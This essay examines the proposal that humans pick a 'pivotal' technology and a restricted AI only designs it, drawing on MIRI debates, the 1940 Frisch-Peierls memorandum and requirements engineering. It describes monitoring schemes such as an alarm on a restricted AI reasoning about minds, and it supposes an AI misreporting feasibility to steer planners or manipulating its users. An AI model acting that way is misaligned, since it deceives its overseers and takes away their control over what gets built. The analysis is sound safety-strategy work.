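# Choosing a decisive technology and leaving only its design to a restricted AI

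## The proposal that humans choose and a restricted AI designs

Some researchers who expect advanced AI to threaten human survival hope that a single use of one new technology could end the danger. But an AI able to invent such a technology might be the sort of AI they fear. One proposal for avoiding this problem is to divide the work between people and a restricted AI, whose reasoning stays within a bounded technical field. People make the strategic choice of which device to build, what to use it for, against whom, when, and what harm and expense to accept. They then write a specification of what the device must do. The AI looks for an engineering solution, meaning a design that meets the specification, with instructions for making the device.

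The parts of this proposal are scattered across essays and comment threads. Many come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and from people who argued with him. He thinks a version of the plan is better than the alternatives he has seen, but he still expects it to fail.

### The acute risk period and the pivotal act

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could cause an irreversible AI catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. The main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do intellectual work across most fields at or above the human level. In Yudkowsky's picture, other groups soon follow the first one to build AGI, because chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Two years after the first group, perhaps five more could destroy the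 world. The leader's own caution therefore does little to prevent a catastrophe. If the leader builds a weak, safe system and stops there, a less careful group builds a stronger one some months later.

A pivotal act is a single action large enough to end the acute risk period. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term dates from a 2015 article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays, and became widely used only after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. The Arbital article defines pivotal acts more broadly, as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". One example is an AI that copies fifty researchers into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they can do decades or centuries of unhurried work on AI safety. The copying alone would not end the danger, but it would greatly improve the odds of a good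 outcome. People who use the term now mostly mean the narrower sense.

Yudkowsky set a high bar for the word "pivotal" because he expected people to stretch it to cover whatever they already wanted to work on. Curing cancer does not qualify, and neither does proving a famous theorem. He also rejected a nuclear strike on every chip factory on earth. A generation later the factories would be rebuilt, or better algorithms would let the old machines run an AGI, and everyone would be back in the same position. The person he was answering fairly objected that if catastrophe were otherwise due within two years, a ten-year delay would multiply the time for safety research at least fivefold, which looks pivotal enough. On Yudkowsky's reading, the effect has to persist after the act. He did accept a swarm of nanomachines (machines built at the scale of molecules) that melts the existing chip farms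 and goes on preventing new ones, since that suspends AGI development indefinitely.

The nanomachine swarm is a version of the standard example, "burn all GPUs". GPUs, graphics processing units, are the chips on which developers train and run large AI models. Yudkowsky says he does not advocate burning them. The machines would have to search the open environment of the whole planet, and he thinks an AI that could run that search safely would be needlessly hard to build. He uses the example as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would take, and asks people who bring him safety proposals whether their method could be used on a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He also chose an act he can disown because every pivotal act he knows of lies far outside what is politically discussable, and he declines to name the one he considers easiest.

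A weak pivotal act is a pivotal act that an AI too limited to be dangerous could carry out or make possible. *Is this a weak pivotal act* describes it as an act that should be safe because of its weakness. Yudkowsky holds that no such act exists. He argues that stopping every other AGI project takes a great deal of power, and that if people could do it with roughly the abilities they already have, they could do it today. They cannot, because the actors they would need to stop are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. An AI that made it possible would therefore have to work out things that people could not, so it would no longer be weak enough to be safe. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who opposes pivotal acts, quotes this argument in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and calls it correct. He would still much rather see many institutions reach the outcome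 together than a single laboratory plan to do it alone, because of how rival laboratories and militaries would react.

The argument, however, treats ability as a single quantity. An AI might surpass every human chemist at designing molecules and know almost nothing about governments. The division of labour depends on that possibility, and is meant to provide safety by limiting what the AI can reason about while letting it be as capable as necessary in its field.

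### Task-directed AGI, and who does the forecasting

The closest early statement of the idea comes from MIRI (2017), in the strategic part of a fundraising appeal. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. This would require a stable period in which people can work out what they want without hurry, which in turn would require an end to the acute risk period. To end the acute risk period, some group would have to use a risk-mitigating technology, and MIRI thought that AGI would arrive before any other means of getting one. It therefore thought the most likely route was an AGI that carries out a fairly small set of concrete scientific and engineering tasks that together would be enough to end the danger. MIRI said that a number of plausible future technologies could serve, but did not name them.

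Some readers took this for MIRI's own programme. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrected them, explaining that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things went well. The post also corrected a misreading of the phrase "minimal aligned AGI". MIRI wanted developers to work as hard as they could on safety and also to give the system only the abilities the job required, because each extra ability adds difficulty and another point of failure. According to a remark in the discussion below the post, an approach looks promising if the system does not even try to search for solutions to problems that nobody wants solved, and bad if the system does search but fails because the developers have put obstacles in its way, such as giving it too little hardware. A restricted AI in the full sense would have to be one that does not try to search for such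 solutions.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task-directed AGI as one meant to follow a series of human orders, each limited enough in scope that a bounded amount of effort and resources can complete it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "genie" and contrasts it with a "sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own account. A genie told to cure a disease stops when it has finished. It has no reason to keep gathering resources, because more effort would not make the task more complete.

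Arbital gives several reasons to expect a genie to be easier to make safe than a sovereign. A genie can ask its user questions before and during a task. Its makers can limit its powers to what its tasks require, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit. Describing one task properly, including the harms to avoid along the way, may also be simpler than describing everything that humans value, but this advantage depends on users being able to work out goals that are both valuable and pivotal. According to Arbital, one disadvantage is that a genie's users face temptation for as long as they use it, while a sovereign's makers face it mainly during development.

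An exchange on the same page between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, clarifies what the condition asks of people. Christiano favoured what he called act-based agents, which predict what instructions a human would give and act on that prediction. He suggested that a genie is distinguished by its reliance on humans to find short-term strategies that achieve long-term value. Yudkowsky replied that a genie does not attempt long-range forecasting, and that "that part is up to the humans". A genie carries out the short-term goals that its programmers select. He added that this turns out well if they have successfully linked those goals to the long-term outcomes they want.

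Christiano raised two objections that matter for the division of labour. One was that if people must take every medium-term and long-term decision themselves, they soon become the bottleneck, and the effort can grow exponentially when they need to consult further AI systems that in turn wait for human decisions. This is a bigger problem for an AI that runs a company or a war than for one that designs a single device, where people could in principle settle the strategy once and hand over the specification. But they avoid the bottleneck only if the specification is good the first time, because every question from the designer requires another human decision.

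In the other, deeper objection, Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out instructions without being able to predict its user quite well. He saw little hope for a direct formula such as "do no harm" that did not involve predicting what the user would call a harm. Yudkowsky thought that a cautious AI could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term consequences of machine-made burritos for society. It would try to avoid unnecessary effects and would report any large effects it expected, so that people could check them. He called this plausibly a lot easier than predicting human judgement, but still not easy. The example favours him because making a burrito has few surprising effects. A device intended to stop every rival AI project on earth has large effects by design, and people would have to tell the wanted ones from the rest.

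Later in the exchange, Christiano observed that the arrangement was odd. In most thinking about controlling AI, humans supply the goals and the machine supplies the ability. Here humans would also supply some of the ability, because the early AI would be worse than they are at some kinds of reasoning, above all reasoning about other humans. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of early genies. The plan works only if people's unaided judgement about which device would end the danger is good enough, and restricting the AI does nothing to improve that judgement.

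### An AI that thinks only about nanotechnology

Yudkowsky described a concrete version of the plan in a comment on an essay by Eric Drexler, the engineer whose books made the case for molecular nanotechnology. Drexler's essay argued that people could apply superintelligent systems safely if they prevented the systems from colluding. Yudkowsky preferred to build one system and keep it ignorant. It would think about nanotechnology and the single application its makers intended, but not about AI design, its programmers, or any other minds. Its makers would also try to make it corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown.

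Keeping the system ignorant at the start would not be enough, because a capable reasoner can work out what nobody has told it. Yudkowsky therefore added an alarm that would go off if the system began to reason about minds, human or artificial. The builders would have an imperfect view of what it was reasoning about. If the alarm went off, they would have to conclude that their basic safety assumptions had failed and close down the whole line of research. If they merely cut off that train of thought and carried on, he wrote, they would die when the twentieth such train escaped detection.

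He compared this with a group of AIs that spy on one another and detect one another's deceptions. Even if they never learn to cooperate, those AIs spend their time thinking about AIs, minds and deception, the subjects he would least like a dangerous system to know about. An AI focused on molecules would have less useful knowledge if it turned out to want something its makers do not. He guessed that people would be much safer with his approach, "albeit still doomed".

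In the comment, the AI is supposed to think about the application as well as the technology, which does not fit neatly with a division of labour in which humans choose and the AI only designs. Yudkowsky said that the application he had in mind was simpler and less fraught than taking apart every GPU, and that he chose not to name it. An outsider therefore cannot judge how much the AI would have to learn about people to design for it. It might well need some psychology if the machines are meant to stop other people from doing something, even though bonding carbon atoms requires none.

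A reader replied by asking how anyone knew that such nanotechnology was physically possible. The reader also suggested that the technologies a pivotal act really needs might be impossible to design without thinking about minds, and asked why anyone should assume otherwise. Yudkowsky responded to the question about physics. He argued that living cells already show what molecular machinery can do, and that stronger chemical bonds should allow machines that are to bacteria "as airplanes to birds". That may be right, but it doesn't answer the question about minds. The reader then said that blind self-copying machines seemed clearly possible, but that machines that seek out computer processors might be a much harder problem, about which bacteria offer less reassurance.

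Recognising a processor still mostly takes knowledge of materials and electronics, so a designer could perhaps do it without considering anyone's mind. The reader's larger question was what else the design must allow for, and neither side in the thread settled it.

### Four premises

People disagree about whether a restricted AI could do such engineering at all. Yudkowsky argues that the best methods for solving one kind of problem carry over to others, just as whatever can drive red cars can drive blue ones, so a mind that could invent nanomachines could also do much else. A commenter on his nanotechnology proposal argued that published experiments are too patchy for even a superintelligence to design working nanomachines from them, because weak data fit many possible realities. On that view, somebody must take a long series of intermediate steps that require a great deal of labour, probably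 by robots. Even if a restricted AI had all the technical skill the job requires, the plan would still rest on four premises.

1. Humans can identify a decisive technology: hardware whose possession and planned use would amount to a pivotal act.
2. Humans can write a specification such that a device meeting it does the job, given the real conditions of use, the opponents and the side effects.
3. An AI can meet the specification without a strategic model of the world, that is, without a representation of people, institutions, their aims and their likely responses that is good enough to plan with.
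4. Humans can check the result.

The third premise is easy to confuse with the technical skill just granted. An AI might have every technical ability it needs and still be unable to finish the task without learning how people will behave, because meeting the specification depends on their behaviour. A chemist can meet the specification "withstands 200 degrees" without predicting what anyone will do, but meeting "cannot be disabled by its targets" requires some idea of what the targets would try.

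The plan needs all four premises. If people cannot say which device would end the danger, they have nothing to specify. If they can name it but leave something out of the specification, the AI may return a design that meets the specification perfectly but does not end the acute risk period. If the AI must understand people and institutions to do its part, it can't be restricted in the way that was supposed to make it safe. If people cannot check the design, they must build and release something very powerful on trust. Yudkowsky denies that humans could check any AI output strong enough to be pivotal.

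The plan works only if all four premises hold, so moderate confidence in each gives rather little confidence in the plan. For illustration, someone who assigned a probability of 0.8 to the first premise, and 0.8 to each later one given that the earlier ones held, would assign about 0.41 to all four holding. The premises also affect one another, sometimes helpfully. If the third premise held, the AI would know nothing about people and would have a hard time deceiving them, so the human checkers would be looking mainly for honest mistakes.

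The planners may also need the AI's help to choose the technology. They might be unable to decide between two candidate devices, or to foresee how opponents would respond to the one they have chosen. The AI can search far more possibilities than they can, but to answer these questions it would need the strategic model of the world that the third premise rules out. The planners can avoid asking only if they answer the questions themselves, well enough that the first device they use is the right one.

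## Whether humans can name the technology in advance

The first premise requires people to choose the right device before it exists. They need to know that it would suffice, meaning that using it as planned would end the acute risk period. They also need to know that it is feasible, meaning that physics allows it and that they could find the materials, money and time to make it before somebody else causes a catastrophe. The plan leaves the AI only to work out how to build it.

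People can know that a technology would suffice without knowing whether it is feasible or how to make it. A switch that could permanently turn off every AI chip on earth would clearly suffice, but nobody knows whether one could exist. People less often know that something is feasible without knowing how to make it, and when they do, it is usually because an example exists in nature. Yudkowsky's argument from living cells is of this kind, because someone who could never design a bacterium can still be sure that self-copying molecular machines are possible. Without an example, people mostly find out that a thing is feasible by working out how to make it, and the plan leaves that work to the AI.

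### The candidates

Machines that seek out and disable AI chips are the most discussed candidate, although Yudkowsky disowns it. To choose it, planners would have to know how little hardware a dangerous AI needs. Yudkowsky's own version would stop anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU, and that limit would have to remain strict enough whatever algorithms people invent later. A sceptic restated the task as destroying anything that can do more than 10^15 calculations per second, "except humans, of course", and thought it would be much easier to set civilisation back a generation than to destroy some computers and spare the rest. Another commenter expected people to find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU.

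If Yudkowsky is right about the easier act he declines to name, at least one person already has the knowledge the premise requires. But nobody else can check whether the act would be enough, whether anyone could build what it needs, or whether he has missed a flaw, so his claim can't count as evidence for the premise.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, has said that the pivotal acts he usually thinks about do not involve physical interference with anyone. In his version, an AGI helps its developers create fast whole-brain emulations, which are software copies of people's brains that think as those people do. The emulations then work out how to build an AI that pursues what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. At the 10,000-fold speed in Arbital's example, a century of work would take less than four days, so the developers would need only a short lead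 once the emulations were running.

Planners who chose brain emulation would have to know in advance that someone can scan a brain in enough detail, that the copy would reason like the original, and that their lead would outlast the years of construction. Nature provides weaker evidence for this than for molecular machines, because brains show that matter can think but not that anyone can scan and copy one. Bensinger accepted that a rival might do something catastrophic in the meantime. He thought this could be avoided if the developers had enough of a lead, worked quickly, and ended up with an AI that could honestly persuade the world to step back, which he called a big ask. One reader found his preferred act much more reasonable than burning all GPUs but could not see how it would uncover every AGI project before one became dangerous.

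In one variant of the emulation plan, the AI would write design software instead of designs. People would check the software's predictions piece by piece, then use it to design the molecular machinery and the brain scanner themselves. Humans would thus do part of the engineering as well as all of the strategy. The variant's proposer admitted that it rests on a large unproven assumption, that an AI could be strong enough to write the software but too weak to manipulate the people using it.

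Bensinger no longer thinks that pivotal acts carried out with AI are the best path. He now favours international agreements that ban dangerous technology, together with human enhancement, so that a future generation can tackle alignment from a better position. Enhancement does not stop anyone from building AGI, so it would suffice only if something else delayed AI development for a long time. Planners would have to know how long, which depends on how well the methods work and how many years the enhanced people need to grow up and learn the field. One commenter on Bensinger's view saw no enhancement effort apart from Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants. The thread also mentions a $20,000 grant for a free program to predict intelligence from a person's genetic data, though the funder expected its predictions to have only a very weak connection to actual IQ.

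The last candidate is hardware that would make an AI treaty verifiable by letting each side confirm that the others are not training forbidden systems. It is the least exotic candidate, and its value depends the most on other people. To choose it, planners would have to know which governments would sign, how much computing the treaty should forbid, and whether a determined state could hide a data centre. Commenters disagree about whether a state could. One predicted that the United States and China would both cheat, and another answered that it would be quite difficult to hide large clusters from each other's secret services, even without inspections like those in nuclear treaties. If developers learned to train dangerous systems across many consumer devices, a treaty would have to cover devices in people's homes, and one participant thought that any mechanism strong enough to prevent such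 training would be quite authoritarian.

Emulation and enhancement don't restrain rivals, so they suffice only if the rivals are slow or something else restrains them. Chip-disabling machines restrain rivals by force, and treaty hardware restrains them with their consent. Whether any of these technologies suffices depends on what other people will do, which a restricted AI isn't supposed to know about.

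### How hard anyone has looked

Yudkowsky says that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and not found one. When someone suggests using AI only for some safe task, he almost always replies either that the task actually requires dangerous thinking or that doing it would not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

Only the second answer bears on whether a device would suffice. The first concerns the thinking needed to invent it, and the division of labour is meant to get around that problem by letting the AI be superhuman in one field. So the failure to find a weak pivotal act does not show that humans cannot name a decisive technology. Yudkowsky himself has named one, or at least a mild overestimate of what is needed, without being able to build it.

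How much the failed search proves also depends on how thorough it was. Bensinger, who argued that people should keep looking for less destructive acts, wrote that there "hasn't been very much serious analysis and debate about pathways", and thought that most people who believe a pivotal act is necessary are unwilling to discuss their ideas in public. If he is right, the public record would look much the same whether or not good candidates exist. The failed search is then weak evidence against the premise, but the lack of debate also means that none of the named candidates has had much expert criticism.

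In a 2024 exchange, a critic found the example acts mostly unbelievable and argued that, without an actual outline of a good act, a narrow superintelligence would be no help, because its users would have to work out the "likely horribly complicated" details themselves. The other participant agreed that this was a difficult problem, but replied that every route to safety he could think of has difficult steps, so people need to compare the routes step by step.

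The critic's point is stronger for questions of policy than for engineering details. The plan assumes that the AI can work out how a machine moves, finds energy and copies itself. But nobody has settled, for any of the candidates, which computers the machines should destroy, whether hospitals and weather services may keep theirs, who can grant an exception and what happens when two governments disagree about one. Like "a cure for cancer", "melt the GPUs" describes a desired result more than a specific technology.

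### Whether the problem is political

The same critic objected more fundamentally that a pivotal act tries to turn a political problem into a technological one. Stopping people from building AGI restricts their freedom, the critic argued, so either a majority agrees to the restriction and enforces it on a minority, or a minority with overwhelming power imposes it on everyone else. The critic called "pivotal act" a pleasant name for the second case, and said that an act the whole world agreed to would be regulation. The critic added that people do not like having weapons pointed at them, even by someone who says it is for their own good.

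The other participant accepted much of this description but disagreed with the critic's inference about arms races. He thought that if pivotal acts became the main plan, most of the relevant people might cooperate, and the race would mainly be between them and those who want to speed up AI regardless. The critic doubted this because many developers already seem to reason that if they do not get there first, somebody worse will.

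The complaint fits chip-disabling machines very well. It fits emulation less well because emulation isn't used against anyone, although the emulations or the AI they build would have to intervene if a rival came close to causing a catastrophe. I think treaty hardware shows why the contrast between political and technological problems is too sharp.

Governments may refuse a treaty that they would sign if they could check that others were keeping it, so a device that lets them check can make the treaty possible. Planners who choose such a device are still predicting how governments will respond, and the AI can't make that prediction for them.

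Critch accepts that humanity needs a large change of direction but objects to one actor bringing it about. His example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is an "AI immune system" that combines a much more secure internet with a network of non-nuclear devices whose electromagnetic pulses shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on everyone, it would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part, Critch would call it a pivotal process. He considers this safer because the world changes a piece at a time, and easier because nobody raises the alarm about a single group planning to transform the world.

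He also argues that the intention itself does harm. A laboratory known to be planning to burn everyone's GPUs would frighten its rivals into trying to get there first. It would have to hire people willing to violate property rights and borders, and its chief executive would have reason to fear that one of them might steal the AI on a thumb drive. Critch predicts in his earlier post, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, that such a team would get along badly and feel pressure to use a powerful technology quickly, before competitors could shut it down or defend themselves. This matters for the first premise because the planners' choice changes the facts they based it on. A device that would suffice with a two-year lead may not suffice once rivals learn of it and cut the lead to six months.

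Yudkowsky replied that Critch's example sounds less alarming only because it is vague. He asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. An engineer in the same discussion doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behaviour, and asked what the system would do if it were in the United States and the suspected AI were in China or Russia. Critch did not argue that the finished system would be enough. He had asked readers to assume so, because his subject was how to get there.

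Bensinger replied that he did not want to narrow the search by ruling out single acts in advance when the problem is already so constrained. He worried that flaws would be harder to see in plans with many actors and steps, and that such plans would run late. He also distinguished two meanings of "safer": doing less harm directly and leading to less harm overall. His example was the American regulator's ban on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of tests did far more harm. Similarly, a cautious project might cause no catastrophe itself but fail to prevent one.

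Other critics of pivotal acts point to nuclear power plants, which engineers make safe with many layers of protection and rarely with a single heroic intervention. Bensinger answered that AGI is a new kind of event, so a general rule about complex systems gives little guidance about it. With a process instead of a single act, the people choosing the technology would have to name many modest devices, but they could watch what each one did and change their minds. Somebody would still have to judge whether the devices together would end the danger, and one participant remarked that many plans that sound helpful would not do that even in combination.

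### A test from 1940

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, did much of what the plan would ask of its human planners. Peierls had calculated in 1939 that a bomb of ordinary uranium would need a critical mass of the order of tons, critical mass being the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. He concluded that the result had nothing to do with weapons. Frisch then wondered what the critical mass would be for pure uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and splits much more readily. Peierls later said that any competent nuclear physicist would have reached similar answers if asked, and that the only unusual thing he and Frisch did was to ask the questions.

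Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, assessed the strategic value of the atomic bomb rather well before anyone had done any of the engineering, although they wrote that they did not feel competent to discuss it. They expected that no structure could resist the bomb. Wind would spread the radioactive material, so the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. They thought Germany might already be developing it, because all the theory was in print. Since no shelter would protect people on a large scale, they argued that the best answer was to threaten Germany with a similar bomb, and that Britain should start production at once even if it never meant to attack with it.

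Frisch and Peierls also said that only the critical size was uncertain, and they were "fairly confident" that it was about a pound. The technical part of the memorandum gives their calculation. They assumed that a uranium-235 nucleus presents a fast neutron with a target of 10 barns, a unit physicists use for such tiny areas. In metal of the density they assumed, a neutron would then travel 2.6 centimetres before splitting a nucleus. The critical radius came out at 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, which gives a sphere of 600 grams.

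The critical mass is about 46 kilograms, some 77 times the Frisch-Peierls estimate, according to Mark Chadwick (2021) in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*. Measurements on metal spheres at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, support a figure of that size. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) derives 50.8 kilograms from them, give or take 2.5. Frisch and Peierls's main mistake was using a target area of 10 barns, when it is about 1.2. Frisch said in 1967 that he had put in "a vastly optimistic figure". Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, calls the result a gross underestimate but argues that choosing 10 barns was not unreasonable at the time.

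In the memorandum's method, the critical radius is inversely proportional to the target area, so the critical mass is inversely proportional to the cube of that area. Changing only the area, to 1.2 barns, gives about 350 kilograms. That is too high, because Frisch and Peierls ignored the neutrons that bounce off nuclei and so stay in the metal for longer. A published American measurement implied an area of only about 0.4 barns, which would have given more than nine tonnes. So with the evidence then in print, the same reasoning could have led to a bomb that one person could lift or to one that no aircraft of the time could carry.

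The error hardly affected some of their conclusions. A larger bomb is just as irresistible and just as deadly to civilians, and their estimate of the explosion, equivalent to about 10,000 tons of TNT, was within roughly a factor of two of both wartime bombs, according to *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021). The error mattered much more to the practical case for starting. They estimated that 100,000 separating tubes would produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, enough for their suggested one-kilogram bomb in ten days. The same plant would need about fifteen months just to produce the correct critical mass.

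Frisch and Peierls's memorandum still prompted the British government to set up the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists, in mid-1940, as *The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts. One member, James Chadwick, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, noticed that the 10-barn figure was far above the American result. He also suspected that the American figure was too low, and started experiments with Frisch in Liverpool to check. By the summer of 1941 the committee thought the most likely critical mass was 9 kilograms, with 43 as a pessimistic estimate. That November an American committee could say only that it was between 2 and 100 kilograms, and the official estimates kept changing until the end of the war.

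In Germany, by contrast, Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the uranium project, gave critical masses from ten kilograms to several tons on different occasions, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016). When he heard about Hiroshima, he said he could not imagine that the Americans had obtained the two tons of uranium-235 he thought they needed. Historians disagree about what he really believed, and a 1942 report to the German army, which may reflect his views, gave 10 to 100 kilograms. But a government whose advisers say a bomb needs tons of uranium-235 has little reason to choose it, even if it understands what a bomb would do.

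Frisch and Peierls foresaw that the bomb would kill civilians, but not who would use it or against whom. They wanted it as a counter-threat to a German bomb, but Germany never built one and surrendered before the first bombs were ready. The United States used them on two Japanese cities.

### Who supplies the feasibility estimate

The 1940 case depended on a number that is a fact about atomic nuclei. Estimating it takes no knowledge of governments or of anyone's intentions, so a restricted AI could do it, probably better than its makers. The plan could therefore be changed so that people list devices they believe would suffice, the AI reports which are feasible and at what size, cost and delay, and people choose among those. The premise would then require less of people, since they would no longer need to know in advance what can be built.

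The planners would still have to put the right device on the list. The AI can't assess a candidate that nobody has thought of, and in 1940 others had failed to ask about pure uranium-235. The planners also couldn't finish judging what would suffice until they heard from the AI, because whether a weapon is decisive depends partly on how many of them a country can make, how soon, and how easily its opponents can copy it. They may therefore have to return to the list after each estimate, which would be a milder form of the human bottleneck that Christiano described.

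The AI's reports would also shape the choice. If it wrongly reports that three of four devices are infeasible, whether through an honest error or because it wants the fourth built, it has in effect chosen the fourth. The MAUD Committee was able to catch Frisch's mistake because a published measurement contradicted it and a cyclotron, a machine that produces beams of fast particles, could settle the matter. For molecular machines or brain scanners, planners would likewise need small experiments to test the AI's estimate before they commit to a device.

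The restricted AI could not give planners some of the estimates they need. To choose chip-disabling machines or draft a treaty sensibly, they must know how little hardware a dangerous AI needs, which is a technical quantity like the critical mass of uranium-235. Yudkowsky's restricted AI must not think about AI design, so people would have to estimate that quantity themselves, for algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

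## What a specification says and how tolerances carry strategic judgements

Once the planners have chosen a device, they must describe it to a designer that does not know why they want it. Software engineers face a milder version of this problem when they write the controller for a lift or a medical machine, and the field of requirements engineering studies how to write such descriptions well. Much of its vocabulary comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who set out their framework in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997).

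These definitions follow the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a student glossary based on that paper. A requirement, R, is something the customer wants to be true in the world. A domain assumption, W, is a relevant fact about the world that holds whatever the machine does. A specification, S, is also something the customer wants, but it concerns only what happens at the machine's boundary with the world, so a builder can implement it directly.

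The planners' work is finished when W and S together entail R, written W, S ⊢ R. If the assumptions are true and the machine meets its specification, the requirement must then be met. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) calls this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* adds that the statements must be consistent with one another. Contradictory statements entail everything, so planners with contradictory assumptions could "prove" that any device would end the acute risk period.

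The formula also explains the difference between verification and validation. Verification checks the design against S. Validation checks S against R, which also requires checking W.

### A turnstile at a zoo

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the example of a zoo turnstile whose lock is controlled by a small computer. A visitor puts in a coin and pushes the barrier, which then turns by itself and lets the visitor in. The zoo wants entries never to outnumber coins, and it wants nobody who has paid to be kept out by the machine. It doesn't ask for coins and entries to alternate, because a teacher may want to pay for a whole class at once.

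The computer cannot act on these requirements directly. It detects coins and pushes, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it has no sensor for entries and no way to make anyone pay. Jackson and Zave therefore looked for facts that connect what the computer can detect and control with what the zoo wants. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries never outnumber pushes. Nobody can push a locked barrier. A hydraulic damper slows the barrier, so at least 760 milliseconds pass between pushes.

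Those facts are W, and with them the zoo's wish about entries can be restated as instructions for the lock. If pushes never outnumber coins, entries can't outnumber coins either. The computer must therefore keep a locked barrier locked while pushes equal coins. When a push uses up the last coin, the computer must lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds, before anyone can push again. When somebody has paid and the barrier is locked, the computer must unlock it within 250 milliseconds and must not lock it again while an unused coin remains.

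A programmer could write the controller from these rules without knowing that it was for a zoo. The zoo's knowledge of teachers and visitors went into R and W, and the rules mention only coins, pushes, locks and milliseconds. Part of Jackson's definition of a specification is that it lets the implementer build the machine "without further environment knowledge". The division of labour between humans and a restricted AI depends on the same property.

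Jackson and Zave also give three rules for telling a specification from a requirement. A specification mentions only events that the machine shares with the world, constrains only events that the machine controls, and refers only to the past and present. "Cannot be disabled by its targets" breaks the last two rules, because the targets control their own attacks, which lie in the future. The planners would have to replace it with something like "still works after an hour at 400 degrees". That is enough only if nobody will attack the device with anything worse, which is a prediction about people and so belongs in W. Writing a proper specification therefore moves the need for strategic knowledge from the AI to the planners.

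For chip-disabling machines, R might be that nobody trains an AI above a certain size for fifty years. W would include how many chips such training takes, where their owners keep them, and how likely governments would be to clear the machines out of a protected data centre. S would describe a machine that recognises certain materials and circuit patterns and breaks them within a week of contact. R and W contain all the strategic information, so an AI that receives only S need not have any of it.

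The planners must also decide how broad a requirement to start from. Jackson and Zave ask whether the turnstile project is really about a turnstile, about admitting visitors, or about the profits of the company that owns the zoo. In the last case the developers might properly recommend free entry, or selling the land. An AI told to "end the acute risk period" would have the same freedom to choose the means, with much more at stake.

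Planners can also choose where the machine's boundary lies. Van Lamsweerde's example is a car handbrake that releases automatically. The driver could press a button or speak a command, or the machine could infer from other signals that the driver wants to move off. With a button, the machine doesn't need to infer the driver's intention. People could likewise give a chip-disabling machine a list of sites or have it recognise dangerous computing. The list leaves more of the judgement to people, but someone has to know which sites to include.

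The inferring handbrake also shows how a wrong assumption defeats a correct design. Its specification is to release the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator to move off. But an engine also speeds up when the air conditioning comes on, which is very likely on a hot day, and then the brake releases when the driver wants to stay put. This would happen even if the programmers implemented the specification perfectly. Van Lamsweerde remarks that air conditioning seems totally unrelated to handbrakes, so a team that studied only handbrakes would probably miss it. He thinks a similar false assumption may have led to a serious incident with an Airbus landing at Warsaw.

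### Where failures arise

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems, the equipment that runs industrial machinery and processes. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentage for each primary cause, shown here with the corresponding number of incidents. Inadequate specification accounts for 44 per cent (15 incidents), changes after commissioning for 20 per cent (7), design and implementation for 15 per cent (5), operation and maintenance for 15 per cent (5), and installation and commissioning for 6 per cent (2). Perfect design and implementation alone would have prevented only five of the 34 incidents.

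In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory examined the potentially significant or catastrophic software errors that testers had found on the Voyager probes (87 errors) and Galileo (122). She concluded that these errors arose most often from differences between the documented requirements and what the spacecraft actually needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system. A designer that worked only from the documented requirements would reproduce both kinds of error, however skilled it was.

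These figures support the idea that specifications are a weak point, but they don't give the chance that any particular specification is wrong. Estimating that would require knowing how many specifications caused no trouble, which neither study counted. HSE's sample is also small, so even if its 34 incidents had been chosen at random, the true share due to specification could plausibly lie between about 29 and 61 per cent. They were not chosen at random, because HSE's *Out of control* (2003) uses case studies to show that people could have prevented obvious defects. The incidents are also more than thirty years old, since the analysis dates from the first edition in 1995.

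Assigning each incident one primary cause also takes judgement. If a controller has no alarm for a jammed valve, one analyst may blame the specification for not requiring an alarm, and another may blame the designer for not thinking of it. The errors Lutz studied came from two missions and turned up before launch, so they show which errors testing can catch but not which ones it misses. Unlike spacecraft, a decisive technology would also have opponents trying to defeat it, which gives its planners more to get wrong.

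### Contingencies that nobody wrote down

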